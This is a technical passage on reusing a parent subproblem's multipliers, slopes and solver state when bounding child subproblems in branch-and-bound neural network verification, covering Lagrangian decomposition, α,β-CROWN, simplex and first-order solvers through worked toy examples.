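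Bunel and colleagues started from an earlier propagation method by Wong and Kolter, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper edge. De Palma and colleagues switched to CROWN because its bounds were much tighter on average in their tests. On the toy network, however, the older method is tighter, as its slope of 0.5 gives a root bound of −1, compared with −2 for CROWN.

A verifier could run a fresh pass in every child as well, and sometimes that would beat inheritance. These are the starting bounds after splitting the second neuron:

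| Start | Positive child | Negative child |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's ρ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fresh CROWN pass | −1 | −2 |
| Fresh Wong–Kolter pass | 0 | −1 |

In the positive child, the Wong–Kolter pass immediately finds the optimum (−1, 1). The guarantee for the parent's ρ is only relative to the parent's bound, so another starting point could give a higher one. Since a pass takes about as much computation as one iteration, evaluating both starting points and keeping the better one would add little computation to the 100 or more iterations that follow. De Palma and colleagues initialize the optimizer by propagation only at the root.

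### An older dual with more multipliers

Two years before the decomposition, Dvijotham and colleagues published another dual for the same purpose. It moves two sets of equalities into the objective, using multipliers μ for the linear layers, Z_k = W_k Y_(k−1) + b_k, and multipliers λ for the activations, Y_k = ReLU(Z_k). Every hidden neuron thus has two multipliers instead of one, and the only remaining explicit constraints are the input set and the ranges of individual inputs and outputs.

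The two duals give the same bound at their optima, the value of the linear program with triangles, but they can differ before the optimizer reaches the optimum. Theorem 2 of De Palma and colleagues states that, for ReLU networks, q(μ) is at least as high as the older bound at (μ, λ) for any λ. The two are equal when λ is obtained by passing μ back through the weights, λ_(k−1) = W_kᵀ μ_k, with the last λ fixed by the output weights. The decomposition therefore searches a smaller space that always contains an optimum, and it doesn't have to learn λ.

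The example shows how a poor λ loosens the bound. When μ is set to the optimal ρ, (−0.5, 0.5), and λ to the value from the theorem, (−2, 1), the older dual also gives −0.5. With the same μ but λ = (0, 0), each neuron's input and output can vary independently. The two inputs then contribute −0.5 each and the second neuron's output contributes −1, for a bound of −2.

Warm starting also works in the older dual. A split narrows the ranges of the neuron's input and output but leaves the dualized equalities unchanged, so the parent's μ and λ meet the same nesting condition. If the parent was solved with the older dual, a child could also take μ alone as its ρ, and by Theorem 2 its starting bound would be at least as high. Bunel and colleagues tested a related shortcut without branching, optimizing the older dual and then evaluating q at its μ. This improved the bound for most images, but optimizing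 q directly was better in the vast majority of cases.

They also compared the duals inside branch and bound, starting every child from its parent's multipliers. They set the number of iterations so that each solver took roughly the same time per bound. Compared with the older dual, the supergradient solver on the decomposition dual cut the average verification time by 12% on the Base and Wide networks and by 23% on Deep. The proximal solver was slightly faster again on all three. Since both duals inherited their multipliers, these gains come from the choice of dual and solver, not from warm starting.

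## Reusing slopes and split multipliers in α,β-CROWN

Unlike a split in Lagrangian decomposition, which leaves every multiplier in place, a split in β-CROWN changes the set of parameters. The verifier keeps a slope α for each unstable neuron and a multiplier β for each split neuron, so splitting a neuron deletes its slope and adds a multiplier that the parent never had. The child can copy all the other parameters from its parent. Its starting bound depends heavily on the initial value of the new β, and can match the parent's bound or fall far below it.

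### The backward pass

As in the two-neuron example, α,β-CROWN works backward from the output in one pass. It keeps a linear lower bound on f, replacing each neuron's output y with a linear function of its input z.

Let A be the coefficient on y when the sweep reaches a neuron, and let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The next step depends on the neuron's state and the sign of A.

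| Neuron | Replacement for Ay | New coefficient on z | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, A ≥ 0 | A·αz | αA | 0 |
| Unstable, A < 0 | A·s(z − l) | sA | −sAl |
| Positive split | Az − βz | A − β | 0 |
| Negative split | βz | β | 0 |

The first two rows restate the earlier rule for unstable neurons, and the last two add β. In the third row, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. Every input of the child has z ≥ 0, so the extra term −βz is zero or negative, and adding it keeps the expression a lower bound on f. A negative split gives z ≤ 0 and y = 0, so the extra term is +βz.

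The new coefficient then passes through the layer's weights and combines with the coefficients from other neurons. Minimizing Az alone ignores the constraint z ≥ 0, so the minimum may occur at an input that the split has excluded. A suitable β enforces the split by raising the expression at such inputs and lowering it at inputs that the child still contains.

Li and colleagues describe the same sweep for networks in which several later operations use the same value. The algorithm processes all of those operations and adds up the coefficients they produce before it relaxes the operation that computed the value. A is therefore a sum over every path to the output, and its sign may differ from that of any single weight. The sign can also change during optimization, because A depends on the slopes and multipliers in later layers.

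The sweep ends with an expression a·x + b in the network's inputs. The bound is its minimum over the input box, reached at a corner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in the notes to their *β-CROWN* code that automatic differentiation gives the bound's gradients with little computation, so the optimizer can adjust every α and β together.

The slope α appears in only one row of the table. While A is negative, changing the neuron's α doesn't change the bound, so the optimizer has no gradient for training it.

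### Converting a lost slope into a multiplier

Suppose the verifier splits an unstable neuron with A ≥ 0. In the parent, the coefficient on z was αA and the constant was zero. The child's constant is also zero, so it reproduces the parent's bound if its coefficient on z is the same. For a positive split this requires A − β = αA, and for a negative split it requires β = αA. The solutions are

- β = (1 − α)A after a positive split,
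- β = αA after a negative split.

Both values are permitted because α lies between 0 and 1 and A is not negative. This conversion is derived from Wang and colleagues' equations and is not a published rule. It works at any depth, as long as the intermediate bounds stay fixed and the child has the same other parameters as the parent. The later layers then give the same A as before and the split neuron gives the same coefficient on z, so the rest of the sweep is identical to the parent's.

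The conversion requires almost no extra computation. The child's first backward pass has already calculated A by the time it reaches the split neuron, so the verifier only has to keep the parent's α for that neuron and multiply two numbers.

In the two-neuron example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) with z1 = z2 = x in [−1, 1], the parent's best bound is −0.5 at α = 0.25. The first neuron has A = 2, so the conversion gives β = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in the positive child (the value found earlier) and β = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 in the negative child. The second neuron is still unstable and contributes −(x + 1)/2 as before.

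| Child | Lower bound as a function of β | Start at β = 0 | Start at the converted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 | −\|1.5 − β\| − 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | −\|β − 0.5\| − 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A new multiplier of zero adds nothing to the expression, but it can leave the child's bound too low. The parent's slope of 0.25 balanced the first neuron against the second. In the positive child, the line y = z replaces that slope and changes the first neuron's contribution from 0.5x to 2x, which is correct for x ≥ 0 but much too low at x = −1. The child excludes x = −1, but with β = 0 the bound still covers that point.

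The optimizer can find the right β by itself, given enough iterations. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, a documentation page for the bound propagation library used in α,β-CROWN, lists the same step size (0.05) and decay factor (0.98) for β that Wang and colleagues used. At those settings, Adam would need 46 iterations to move β from 0 to 1.5 and 12 to move it from 0 to 0.5. In this example, those iterations would only bring the children's bounds back to −0.5, the best either can reach.

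Under these settings, the steps add up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.98) = 2.5, however long the optimizer runs. Whether 2.5 is enough depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the output by 10 does not change whether f is positive, but it also multiplies A by 10, so the positive child would need β = 15. Slopes do not have this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1. The conversion is proportional to A, so it adjusts to the scale.

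Starting from β = 0 can also be better. Suppose the parent stopped early at α = 0.9, where its bound is −1.8. The converted multiplier for the negative child is 1.8, which gives the same bound of −1.8, while β = 0 gives −1. The conversion guarantees only that the child's bound is no worse than its parent's. A verifier could evaluate both values with one more backward pass and keep the better one.

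### Neurons with a negative coefficient

The second neuron in the example has A = −1, so the parent uses the triangle's upper edge, which gives z the negative coefficient sA. Matching this coefficient would require β = (1 − s)A for a positive split and β = sA for a negative split. Both values are negative, so no permitted β reproduces the parent's expression.

With one hidden layer, this does not matter. After a positive split with β = 0, the child uses Az where its parent used A·s(z − l). The upper edge s(z − l) is at least z between l and u, and A is negative, so the child's expression is at least as high as the parent's. After a negative split with β = 0, the child uses 0 where its parent used A·s(z − l), which is zero or negative. In both cases the child's expression is at least as high as the parent's at every point of the input box, so its minimum is too. The argument requires z to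 stay between l and u over the whole box. With one hidden layer, z is an exact linear function of x, so this holds as long as the verifier keeps limits that it computed for the whole box.

Both children of the second neuron start at the parent's −0.5, in line with this argument. The best slope α is 0.5 in the positive child and 0 in the negative child, so the optimizer only has to move α from 0.25 to that value.

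auto_LiRPA's initial step size for slopes is 0.5. With that step size, Adam's first step in the negative child would take α from 0.25 to −0.25. Clipping α to the permitted range would then set it to exactly 0, so that child would be finished after one iteration. In the positive child, a step of the same size would take α to 0.75, past the best value, and the bound would again be −0.5.

When A is negative, the children lack a multiplier on the neuron's range. Suppose the positive child also had the constraint z ≤ u, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. Setting γ = (1 − s)|A| adds γ(z − u) to the expression, which restores both the parent's coefficient and its constant. In the negative child, the constraint z ≥ l with γ = s|A| does the same. β-CROWN's linear program leaves out these constraints after a split, while Lagrangian decomposition keeps them and can therefore copy ρ for every neuron, whatever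 the sign of A.

### Why depth removes the guarantee

In a deeper network, z is no longer a linear function of x because it depends on earlier neurons, which the backward pass also replaces with lines. Changing the coefficient on z changes the coefficients on those neurons, and their inherited slopes may not suit the new coefficients.

A small network with two hidden layers is enough to make the bound fall. Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], let w = y − 0.5 be the input to a neuron in the second layer, and let

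f(x) = y − ReLU(w) − 0.25x,

where y and x also reach the output through stable neurons. Interval arithmetic puts w between −0.5 and 0.5. The neuron on w has A = −1, and its upper edge is (w + 0.5)/2, which equals y/2. The parent's sweep therefore continues with

0.5y − 0.25x ≥ (0.5α − 0.25)x,

where α is the slope for y. The best bound is 0, at α = 0.5. (That would already prove f ≥ 0, but an independent term elsewhere in a larger network could leave the parent unproved, and only the change in the bound matters here.)

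After a negative split on w, its ReLU outputs zero and the expression becomes y − 0.25x. At the inherited α = 0.5 this gives 0.25x, so the child's starting bound is −0.25, lower than its parent's. With α still at 0.5, a positive β lowers the bound further, to −0.25 − β. The child from the positive split starts at 0.25.

The split has doubled the coefficient on y from 0.5 to 1. With the slope held at 0.5, the coefficient passed on to x doubles as well, and it no longer cancels the term −0.25x. The child would do better to hold the product αA fixed instead of α. If A is the old coefficient on an earlier neuron and A′ is the new one, the slope that keeps the product is

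α′ = αA/A′.

In the example this gives 0.5 × 0.5/1 = 0.25, which brings the child back to 0.

In Lagrangian decomposition, too, the child inherits the product αA, because a ρ taken from bound propagation equals −αA for an unstable neuron with A ≥ 0. Copying ρ fixes the size of the term that reaches the earlier layers, while copying α fixes only the ratio of that term to A. The two are equivalent when A stays the same, but they can give different starting bounds if a split in a later layer changes A.

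Rescaling the slope is not always possible. If A′ is positive but smaller than αA, the required slope would exceed 1. If A′ is negative, the neuron switches to its upper edge, which does not depend on α. The decomposition can still use the same ρ in both cases, and by the nesting argument its bound does not fall. A β-CROWN child would need ordinary optimization or the range multipliers above.

In many splits the bound still rises, as it did in the positive child, because the change in the coefficient on z raises it by more than the mismatched slopes lower it.

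### Which neurons need the conversion

How much the conversion can save depends on which neurons the verifier splits. When the parent's parameters are optimal and the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the parent's relaxed solution must place a neuron with A > 0 on one of the triangle's two lower edges. Those edges are the graph of the ReLU itself, so splitting the neuron leaves at least one child with no better bound than the parent, as happened with the first neuron of the example. This is a reason to avoid splitting such neurons. Only neurons with A < 0 contribute a gap, because their relaxed outputs can lie on the upper edge.

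De Palma and colleagues use this gap directly in UPB, a rule for choosing the next split. They score each unstable neuron by the constant that its upper edge contributes to the β-CROWN bound, because that constant disappears after the split. The score is |A| × (−ul)/(u − l) when A is negative, and zero otherwise. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron scores 0 and the second scores 0.5, so UPB splits the second neuron, where β = 0 is a safe starting value. The bounding step already produces the dual values needed for the scores, and computing all the scores takes about as long as one gradient backpropagation.

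A verifier using UPB would therefore split a neuron with A ≥ 0 only if every score were zero. Other rules, such as FSB, may split these neurons more often. De Palma and colleagues describe FSB as a common choice for β-CROWN. It combines quick estimates from a looser propagation method with CROWN-like bounding computations, whose number grows with the depth of the network. The looser method uses its own slopes, so its coefficient on a neuron may have a different sign from the one in the optimized bound.

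A parent's parameters are also rarely optimal in practice, because the verifier stops optimizing them early. If a verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds, splitting a neuron with A > 0 may also help by tightening relaxations in later layers. The conversion would be useful in both situations.

### Multipliers from earlier splits

A subproblem deep in the search tree has many split neurons, and their β values may have been optimized over many iterations while bounding its ancestors. Its child keeps the same split constraints, so it can copy these values unchanged and needs a new β only for the newest split.

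Resetting the older multipliers can undo useful optimization. In the example, suppose the optimizer has found β1 = 1.5 for the positive child of the first neuron, and we then split the second neuron, which adds a new multiplier β2.

| Grandchild | Expression | Start at β1 = 1.5, β2 = 0 | Start with both at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (1 − β1 − β2)x | −0.5 | −1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (2 − β1 + β2)x | −0.5 | −2 |

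Both grandchildren can reach 0. For the one with z2 ≤ 0, Adam at the step sizes given earlier would need 12 iterations to raise β1 from 1.5 to 2, and 80 to raise it from 0. For the one with z2 ≥ 0, it would need 12 from either start. Resetting the multipliers to 0 puts them further away but lets both rise together, whereas from the inherited values β1 has to fall alone because β2 is already 0.

In the verifier that De Palma and colleagues built around β-CROWN, a child inherits its parent's values for the older multipliers, but the parent has no value for the newest one. The verifier also keeps its intermediate bounds fixed, so the exact form of the conversion would apply to it.

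α,β-CROWN also allows three starting policies. A child could copy only the slopes, copy the slopes and the older multipliers while setting the new multiplier to zero, or copy both and convert the lost slope. The starting bounds above were calculated for each policy, not measured by running the released program, and the equations alone do not determine which policy its code follows.

### Neurons that become stable without a split

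If the verifier recomputes the bounds on other neurons after a split, some of them may become stable too. These neurons lose their slopes, as the split neuron does, but may not gain multipliers.

In the example, both neurons have the same input, so the split z2 ≥ 0 also implies z1 ≥ 0. A verifier that detects this would treat the first neuron as stable and replace it with the line y1 = z1. With β2 = 0, the child's expression becomes 2x − x = x, and its starting bound is −1. If the verifier ignored the implied limit and kept the slope of 0.25, the child would start at −0.5, so using the better limit makes the starting bound worse.

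Treating the implied limit as if it came from a split fixes the problem. The first neuron then gets its own multiplier, the conversion sets it to 1.5, and the child starts at −0.5 again. Even without this step, the optimizer can recover here, because β2 = 1 brings the bound to 0. Keeping the root's intermediate bounds, or updating only those of the split neuron as Wang and colleagues do, also avoids the problem but makes the relaxations looser.

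Wang and colleagues report that optimizing the intermediate bounds together with the final bound can give tighter bounds than typical verifiers based on linear programming. This joint optimization also makes the conversion harder, because each intermediate bound comes from its own backward pass, with its own A at the split neuron. A β that preserves the final bound will generally not preserve the others, so the verifier would need a separate conversion for each pass.

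### Splits of the input box

This question does not arise in Li and colleagues' control problems because the verifier splits the input box instead of splitting neurons, so no slope disappears and no β is needed. If the limits stay fixed, the inherited slopes give the same expression a·x + b as in the parent, and the minimum of that expression over half the box cannot be lower than over the whole box.

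New limits can then make the child's bound much tighter. Cutting the example's box at x = 0 makes both neurons stable in each half. The expression becomes 2x − x = x for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x between −1 and 0, so both halves are proved before any optimizer step. Both neurons lose their slopes, but no β is needed because the smaller box already excludes the inputs that caused trouble. But for neurons that stay unstable, a recomputed upper edge changes the coefficients passed to earlier layers, and the slopes inherited there can be mismatched, as in the two-layer example.

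### Curved activations

Unlike most nonlinear functions, a ReLU becomes linear after one split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* presents GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits other functions, including sigmoid, tanh, sine and the multiplications in LSTMs and vision transformers. These functions have no natural splitting point like the ReLU's zero, so GenBaB optimizes splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table to use during verification.

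After such a split, the function is still curved in both children, so each still needs a relaxation. The bounding lines may have adjustable parameters. Where a function is concave, for example, Li and colleagues use a tangent as the upper line and the secant between the two limits as the lower line. The tangent point is the adjustable parameter, as α is for ReLU.

A parent's tangent is always valid in the child, because a line that lies above the function over an interval also lies above it over any part of that interval. The verifier can therefore copy the line unchanged. But if it stores only the tangent point and requires that point to lie within the child's limits, the parent's point may fall outside them and be unusable.

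For example, a parent might bound tanh on the interval from 0 to 2, where it is concave, with A = −1 and a tangent at 0.5. If the split is at z = 1, the child with z ≤ 1 can keep this tangent point. For the child with z ≥ 1, the nearest permitted point is 1. The tangent there is lower over the child's whole interval, so it is a tighter relaxation, but its slope is 0.42 instead of 0.79. As with ReLU, the new slope can work less well with the other neurons' slopes when the input box still includes points with z < 1.

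A multiplier on the split constraint z ≥ 1 can restore the balance. Let h be the activation function, t the old tangent point and p the new one, at the split. Setting

β = |A| × (h′(t) − h′(p))

gives the child the parent's coefficient on z. In the example, β is about 0.37. The constant improves as well, by |A| times the height of the old tangent above the function at p, which is about 0.09. With the other parameters and limits unchanged, the child therefore starts 0.09 higher than its parent. ReLU's conversion only matched the parent's bound, so tanh does slightly better here.

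Like the ReLU's upper edge, the secant has no free parameter, has a slope that changes with the limits, and would need a negative β to match the parent's coefficient. Here too, reproducing the parent's expression requires a multiplier on the child's other limit, the one the split did not create.

GenBaB's step sizes also affect how much a poor starting β matters. The configuration for its power-flow problems, published by zhouxingshi in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, sets the step size for β to 0.5, ten times auto_LiRPA's default. At that rate, a multiplier could go from 0 to the 1.5 needed in the ReLU example in three or four iterations. But larger steps overshoot more easily, so they don't fully replace a good starting value.

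### Constraints on several neurons

MN-BaB, a verifier that Ferrari and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds constraints that link several neurons in a layer. Each constraint has its own non-negative multiplier, another kind of parameter that a child could inherit.

Such a constraint can close a gap that no slope can. In the two-neuron example the inputs are equal, so the outputs satisfy y2 − y1 ≤ 0. With a multiplier of 1 on this constraint, the expression for f becomes

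2y1 − y2 + (y2 − y1) = y1,

which is at least 0 when α = 0. The root's bound is then 0 and no split is necessary, whereas the best bound with separate triangles was −0.5.

If the verifier still needs to split, the child can keep any constraint that holds for every input of the parent, because it also holds for every input of the child. The child can copy the constraint's multiplier unchanged, much as it copies ρ in Lagrangian decomposition. The verifier converts a lost slope as before, except that A now includes the shared constraints' contributions. If the verifier instead generates new constraints for the child, the old multipliers may not correspond to any of them, and copying them by position would attach them to unrelated constraints. The bound would still be valid, because any non-negative multiplier is permitted, but it could start far below the parent's.

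## Reusing the solver's own state

Slopes and multipliers determine a subproblem's bound, but a solver also builds up information about how to improve that bound. A simplex solver ends with a basis, Adam with running averages of past gradients, and a cutting-plane method with a list of useful constraints. A verifier can pass this state to the children.

### Resuming the simplex method

The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from vertex to vertex. With n variables, n constraints that hold with equality define a vertex, and a basis records which constraints those are. Each of them has a multiplier, and all other multipliers are zero. A basis is optimal if it meets two conditions:

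- Primal feasibility: the vertex satisfies all the other constraints.
- Dual feasibility: every multiplier has its permitted sign.

The multipliers depend on the objective and the coefficients of the constraints, but not on the constraints' constant terms. Tightening a variable's bound changes only a constant term, so the parent's basis keeps its multipliers and stays dual feasible, though it may no longer be primal feasible.

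The dual simplex method is designed for this situation. It picks a violated constraint and raises that constraint's multiplier from zero, adjusting the other multipliers to balance the objective. When one of those others reaches zero, its constraint leaves the basis and the violated one takes its place. This exchange, called a pivot, never lowers the bound.

If the program has a variable for the difference y − z, a ReLU split can be imposed by tightening variable bounds alone. A positive split sets the upper bound of that variable and the lower bound of z to zero, and a negative split sets the upper bounds of y and z to zero. The parent's triangle constraints can stay because they remain true in both children.

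In the two-neuron example, where f = 2y1 − y2, the parent's optimal vertex is x = 0, y1 = 0, y2 = 0.5. After a split on the second neuron, this vertex violates y2 ≤ x in the positive child and y2 ≤ 0 in the negative child. The table shows the multipliers before and after one pivot.

| Constraint | Parent | Positive child | Negative child |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 ≥ x | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| y1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
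| y2 ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New constraint | – | 1 | 1 |
| Lower bound | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

One pivot brings each child to its best bound. With a step size of 0.2, the supergradient method needed seven steps for the positive child and never got above −0.1 for the negative one. On a large network, however, a pivot takes much longer than a supergradient step, and pivots have to run one after another.

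The basis can lose dual feasibility if the verifier recomputes intermediate bounds, because the coefficients of the triangle's upper edge depend on them. If the first neuron's output weight were 0.6 instead of 2, the parent's multiplier on y1 ≥ 0 would be 0.1. If a new lower limit of −0.5 on z2 then raised the upper edge's slope from 1/2 to 2/3, the same basis would need a multiplier of about −0.07 on that constraint, but the multiplier cannot be negative. The solver would have to repair the basis before dual simplex could continue. This matters for BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves its linear programs with the commercial solver Gurobi, because De Palma and colleagues describe it as updating the relevant intermediate bounds after every split.

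A basis is also reusable when only the objective changes. In a test without branching, De Palma and colleagues solved nine linear programs per image, one for each wrong class, and started Gurobi on each program from the solution to the previous one. The old vertex stays feasible, but its multipliers may have the wrong signs, so primal simplex is the natural method to resume.

Integer programming solvers rely heavily on inherited bases. One use is strong branching, which tests candidate splits by solving the linear programs of both children. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* how NVIDIA's solver cuOpt starts dual simplex from the root's optimal basis for every candidate. They point out that these runs generally need very few pivots, and that an earlier study overstated the advantage of graphics processors because its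 comparison omitted this warm start.

### Interior-point and first-order solvers

Interior-point methods benefit less from a parent's solution. They keep every inequality strictly satisfied and every multiplier strictly positive, and they gradually reduce the product of each constraint's slack and its multiplier towards zero. By the end of the parent's run, these products are tiny and the point lies almost on the boundary. A split can put the point outside the child's feasible region. In the example, the parent's solution violates y2 ≤ x by 0.5, so the solver has to move well inside the child's region before it can make progress. It could save an earlier, more central point for the children, but it would have to repeat the later iterations.

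*cuPDLPx* (2025) contrasts the simplex method's ability to warm-start with the scalability of interior-point methods, and presents a first-order solver for GPUs. The solver is based on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which alternates between updating the variables and updating the multipliers. Each iteration consists mostly of two matrix–vector products, which a GPU can compute for many subproblems at once.

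In *B³-PWL*, Guan, Luo and colleagues (2026) build a branch-and-bound solver for piecewise-linear problems around a batched version of cuPDLPx. Each child differs from its parent only in variable bounds, as in a ReLU split, yet the solver handles it essentially from scratch. PDHG, the first-order method cuPDLPx uses, has no simplex basis to pass from parent to child. Guan, Luo and colleagues suggest transferring the scaling of the iterates, the primal weight (which sets the ratio between the two step sizes) or part of the restart history. To their knowledge, how to do this is an open problem for first-order methods in integer programming.

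B³-PWL simplifies and rescales each child's linear program separately. The parent's and child's programs can therefore have different numbers of variables, and a solution copied from the parent would need translating. Lagrangian decomposition avoids this because every child has the same ρ entries in the same units.

The PDHG loop and its setup take 74% of B³-PWL's branch-and-bound time, so fewer iterations could save a lot of time. On 43 test problems, B³-PWL took a shifted geometric mean of 7.0 seconds, compared with 55.0 for cuOpt and 1.0 for Gurobi. These totals also reflect differences in branching, cuts and presolving, so they do not measure how much a warm start helps.

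In a more direct comparison by Blin and colleagues, their batched PDHG solver on one graphics processor performed full strong branching 12 times as fast as cuOpt's warm-started dual simplex on eight threads for auction problems, and 489 times as fast for facility location problems. When many linear programs share the same matrix, solving them in parallel can therefore save more time than inheriting a basis. But dual simplex on 28 threads, limited to 200 pivots per subproblem, was faster on most instances of MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of integer programs.

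They also tested the solver on neural network verification problems, where it tightened each variable's bounds by minimizing and maximizing that variable. On average, it was 25.7 times as fast as Gurobi's dual simplex run sequentially, about the speedup 26 processor cores would give with perfect parallelism. To keep the bounds sound, they tightened the solver's tolerance to 10⁻⁸ and added a safety margin to each result. Lagrangian decomposition needs no such margin when stopped early, because every ρ gives a valid bound.

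### Why the first step can undo an inheritance

The dual solvers inside neural network verifiers can start from the parent's parameters without difficulty, but their first steps may move far away from them. Adam is especially prone to this. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradients and another, v, of their squares. With the usual settings, a new gradient g updates them as

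m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².

Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, then moves the parameter by the step size times m/√v. On the first iteration, the corrected averages are g and g², so the ratio is 1 or −1 for any nonzero gradient. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full step size, however small that gradient is.

The damage occurs in the positive child of the example's first neuron, where the inherited ρ = (−0.5, 0.5) is already optimal, with a bound of −0.5. But q is not differentiable at this point, and the supergradient is not zero. If the solver breaks the tie between the second neuron's corners by choosing (−1, 0), the supergradient is (−1, −2) and Adam lowers both multipliers by the step size.

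| Step size | ρ after one step | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.6, 0.4) | −0.8 |
| 0.01 | (−0.51, 0.49) | −0.53 |

Since q is concave, one step can lower the bound by at most the step size times the sum of the absolute differences between the copies at the new point. If the copies differed by 0.5 on average across 6,244 neurons, this limit would be about 31 for a step size of 10⁻² and 3.1 for 10⁻³. The actual loss should be smaller, because the changes partly cancel.

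De Palma and colleagues used a smaller initial step size inside branch and bound to account for the parent initialization. When they ran their supergradient solver without branching, starting from CROWN, they decreased the step size from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. Inside branch and bound, they started at 10⁻³. They used the same schedules for the older dual of Dvijotham and colleagues.

Their final verifier, BaDNB, uses the proximal solver, which updates ρ by the copies' disagreement divided by the weight η. Without branching, η rises from 10 to 500 and the solver uses momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. In the search tree, η stays at 100 and the solver doesn't use momentum. The first update therefore multiplies the disagreement by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same tenfold reduction as in the supergradient schedule.

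Smaller steps also limit how far the child's multipliers can move. If each step moves a multiplier by at most about the step size, 160 iterations of the supergradient schedule used inside the tree can move it by about 0.09. An initial step size of 10⁻² would allow about 0.8. A child whose best ρ is far from its parent's may run out of iterations before reaching it, although its descendants can continue from where it stopped.

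The problem is worse for slopes, where auto_LiRPA's default step size of 0.5 is half the permitted range. Suppose a split elsewhere in a larger network leaves the two-neuron part unchanged and the inherited slope is α = 0.24, which gives a bound of −0.52. The first Adam step would move the slope to 0.74, where the bound is −1.48. The optimizer would then need more steps to return to the inherited value.

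### Running averages and schedules

Another way to protect inherited values would be to pass on Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v). Near a crease, a parent's gradient often keeps changing sign. If it alternates between g and −g for long enough, |m| settles at about 5% of |g|, while √v stays close to |g|. The child's first step is then about 5% of the step size, whereas a reset optimizer would take a full step.

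The drawback is a slower response when the split does require a change. If the child's gradient stays at g from then on, m needs about ten iterations to reach 65% of g. That is a small part of the 160 iterations in De Palma and colleagues' supergradient runs, but half of the 20 that Wang and colleagues use. A new split multiplier has no history, so its averages have to start at zero in any case.

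Inheriting Adam's averages also complicates batching. The solver has to carry each subproblem's averages into its next batch and keep separate iteration counts for bias correction when subproblems differ in age. The initialization De Palma and colleagues describe uses only the parent's dual variables. Their smaller initial step would be most useful if Adam's averages are reset in each child.

The step-size schedule should usually restart too. Wang and colleagues' decay factor of 0.98 reduces the step size to 67% of its initial value after 20 iterations. If a single schedule continued through ten generations of 20 iterations each, the step size would fall to 1.8% of its initial value. For β, that would be about 0.0009 instead of 0.05, too small to move a new multiplier from 0 to 1.5 in a reasonable number of iterations.

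BaDNB does pass one running average down the tree, which it uses to decide how many iterations to run. For a subproblem p with lower bound L(p), it computes

i(p) = a·[L(p) − L(parent)] + (1 − a)·i(parent),

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value i(p) estimates how much each further split is improving the bound. The verifier compares it with the gain from running more iterations, which it measures on the first subproblem it meets at depth 4 and adjusts for the extra time. When splitting becomes the less productive option, it increases the number of iterations.

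On the Wide network, this adjustment reduced the average number of subproblems from 43,953 to 11,259 and the average time from 230 to 166 seconds. The formula works best with warm starts, because if every child started cold, L(p) − L(parent) would mix the effect of the split with that of an unfinished optimization.

### Keeping the best iterate

An optimizer's last parameters may not be its best ones. In the supergradient example for the positive child of the second neuron, the bound reached −0.1 after four steps but fell to −0.4 after six. If the solver stopped there and saved its last ρ, any children would start from a bound of −0.4 under the original relaxation. Saving the ρ from step four would let them start at −0.1 or better.

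Keeping the parameters that gave the best bound takes little extra work. The solver already evaluates the bound at each iteration, so it only has to compare the result with the best so far and copy the parameters when the bound improves. In a batch, it does this separately for each subproblem, because subproblems reach their best bounds at different iterations. It also has to evaluate the bound once more after the last update.

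Keeping the best iterate also limits the damage from a large first step. The inherited parameters are the first candidate, so neither the reported bound nor the parameters saved for the next generation can be worse than the starting point. The iterations wasted by the large step are still lost. If the verifier also passes on Adam's moving averages, it should save them from the same iteration as the best parameters, because the averages from the last iteration describe gradients around a different point.

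### When the set of constraints changes

Some verifiers use relaxations that are tighter than the triangle but have many more constraints. De Palma and colleagues cite one with exponentially many, where each constraint on a neuron corresponds to a subset of that neuron's inputs. A solver cannot store a multiplier for every constraint, so an active-set method keeps multipliers for only a selected few and treats the rest as zero, which is always permitted. It can then add constraints that the current relaxed solution violates.

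Tighter relaxations can shrink the search tree considerably. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an active-set verifier from De Palma's group averaged 12,005 branches and 382 seconds on the Base network, while a Lagrangian decomposition verifier with the same branching rule averaged 195,480 branches and 808 seconds. Each method's figures come from its own authors, so hardware differences may account for some of the gap in time.

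A child can inherit both the active set and its multipliers, as it can with constraints on several neurons. Adding a constraint doesn't change the starting bound, because the new multiplier starts at zero. Similarly, the simplex method can continue from the old basis after new cuts, because that basis remains dual feasible with a zero multiplier for each cut.

Removing a constraint is riskier. In the two-neuron example, the constraint y2 ≤ y1 with a multiplier of 1 raised the root's bound to 0, with slope α = 0. If a child drops this constraint but keeps the slope, its bound falls to −1, below the −0.5 that separate triangles can reach, because the slope was optimized with the constraint in place. Removing a constraint whose multiplier is zero does not loosen the bound, so a verifier that needs to shorten its list should remove those constraints first.

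A constraint that the verifier derives from the original problem holds throughout the tree. If the verifier uses a subproblem's splits to derive a constraint, only that subproblem and its descendants can use it. The subproblem's sibling cannot reuse that constraint or the subproblem's intermediate bounds.

A proved subproblem can also yield a constraint for the rest of the search. If the verifier has proved every input with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 safe, any remaining counterexample must have z1 < 0 or z2 > 0. In a later child with z1 ≥ 0, this constraint reduces to z2 > 0, so the verifier can treat it as a split with its own β. The new bound may be higher than the child's true minimum because it ignores inputs already proved safe, but it is still enough to rule out a counterexample.

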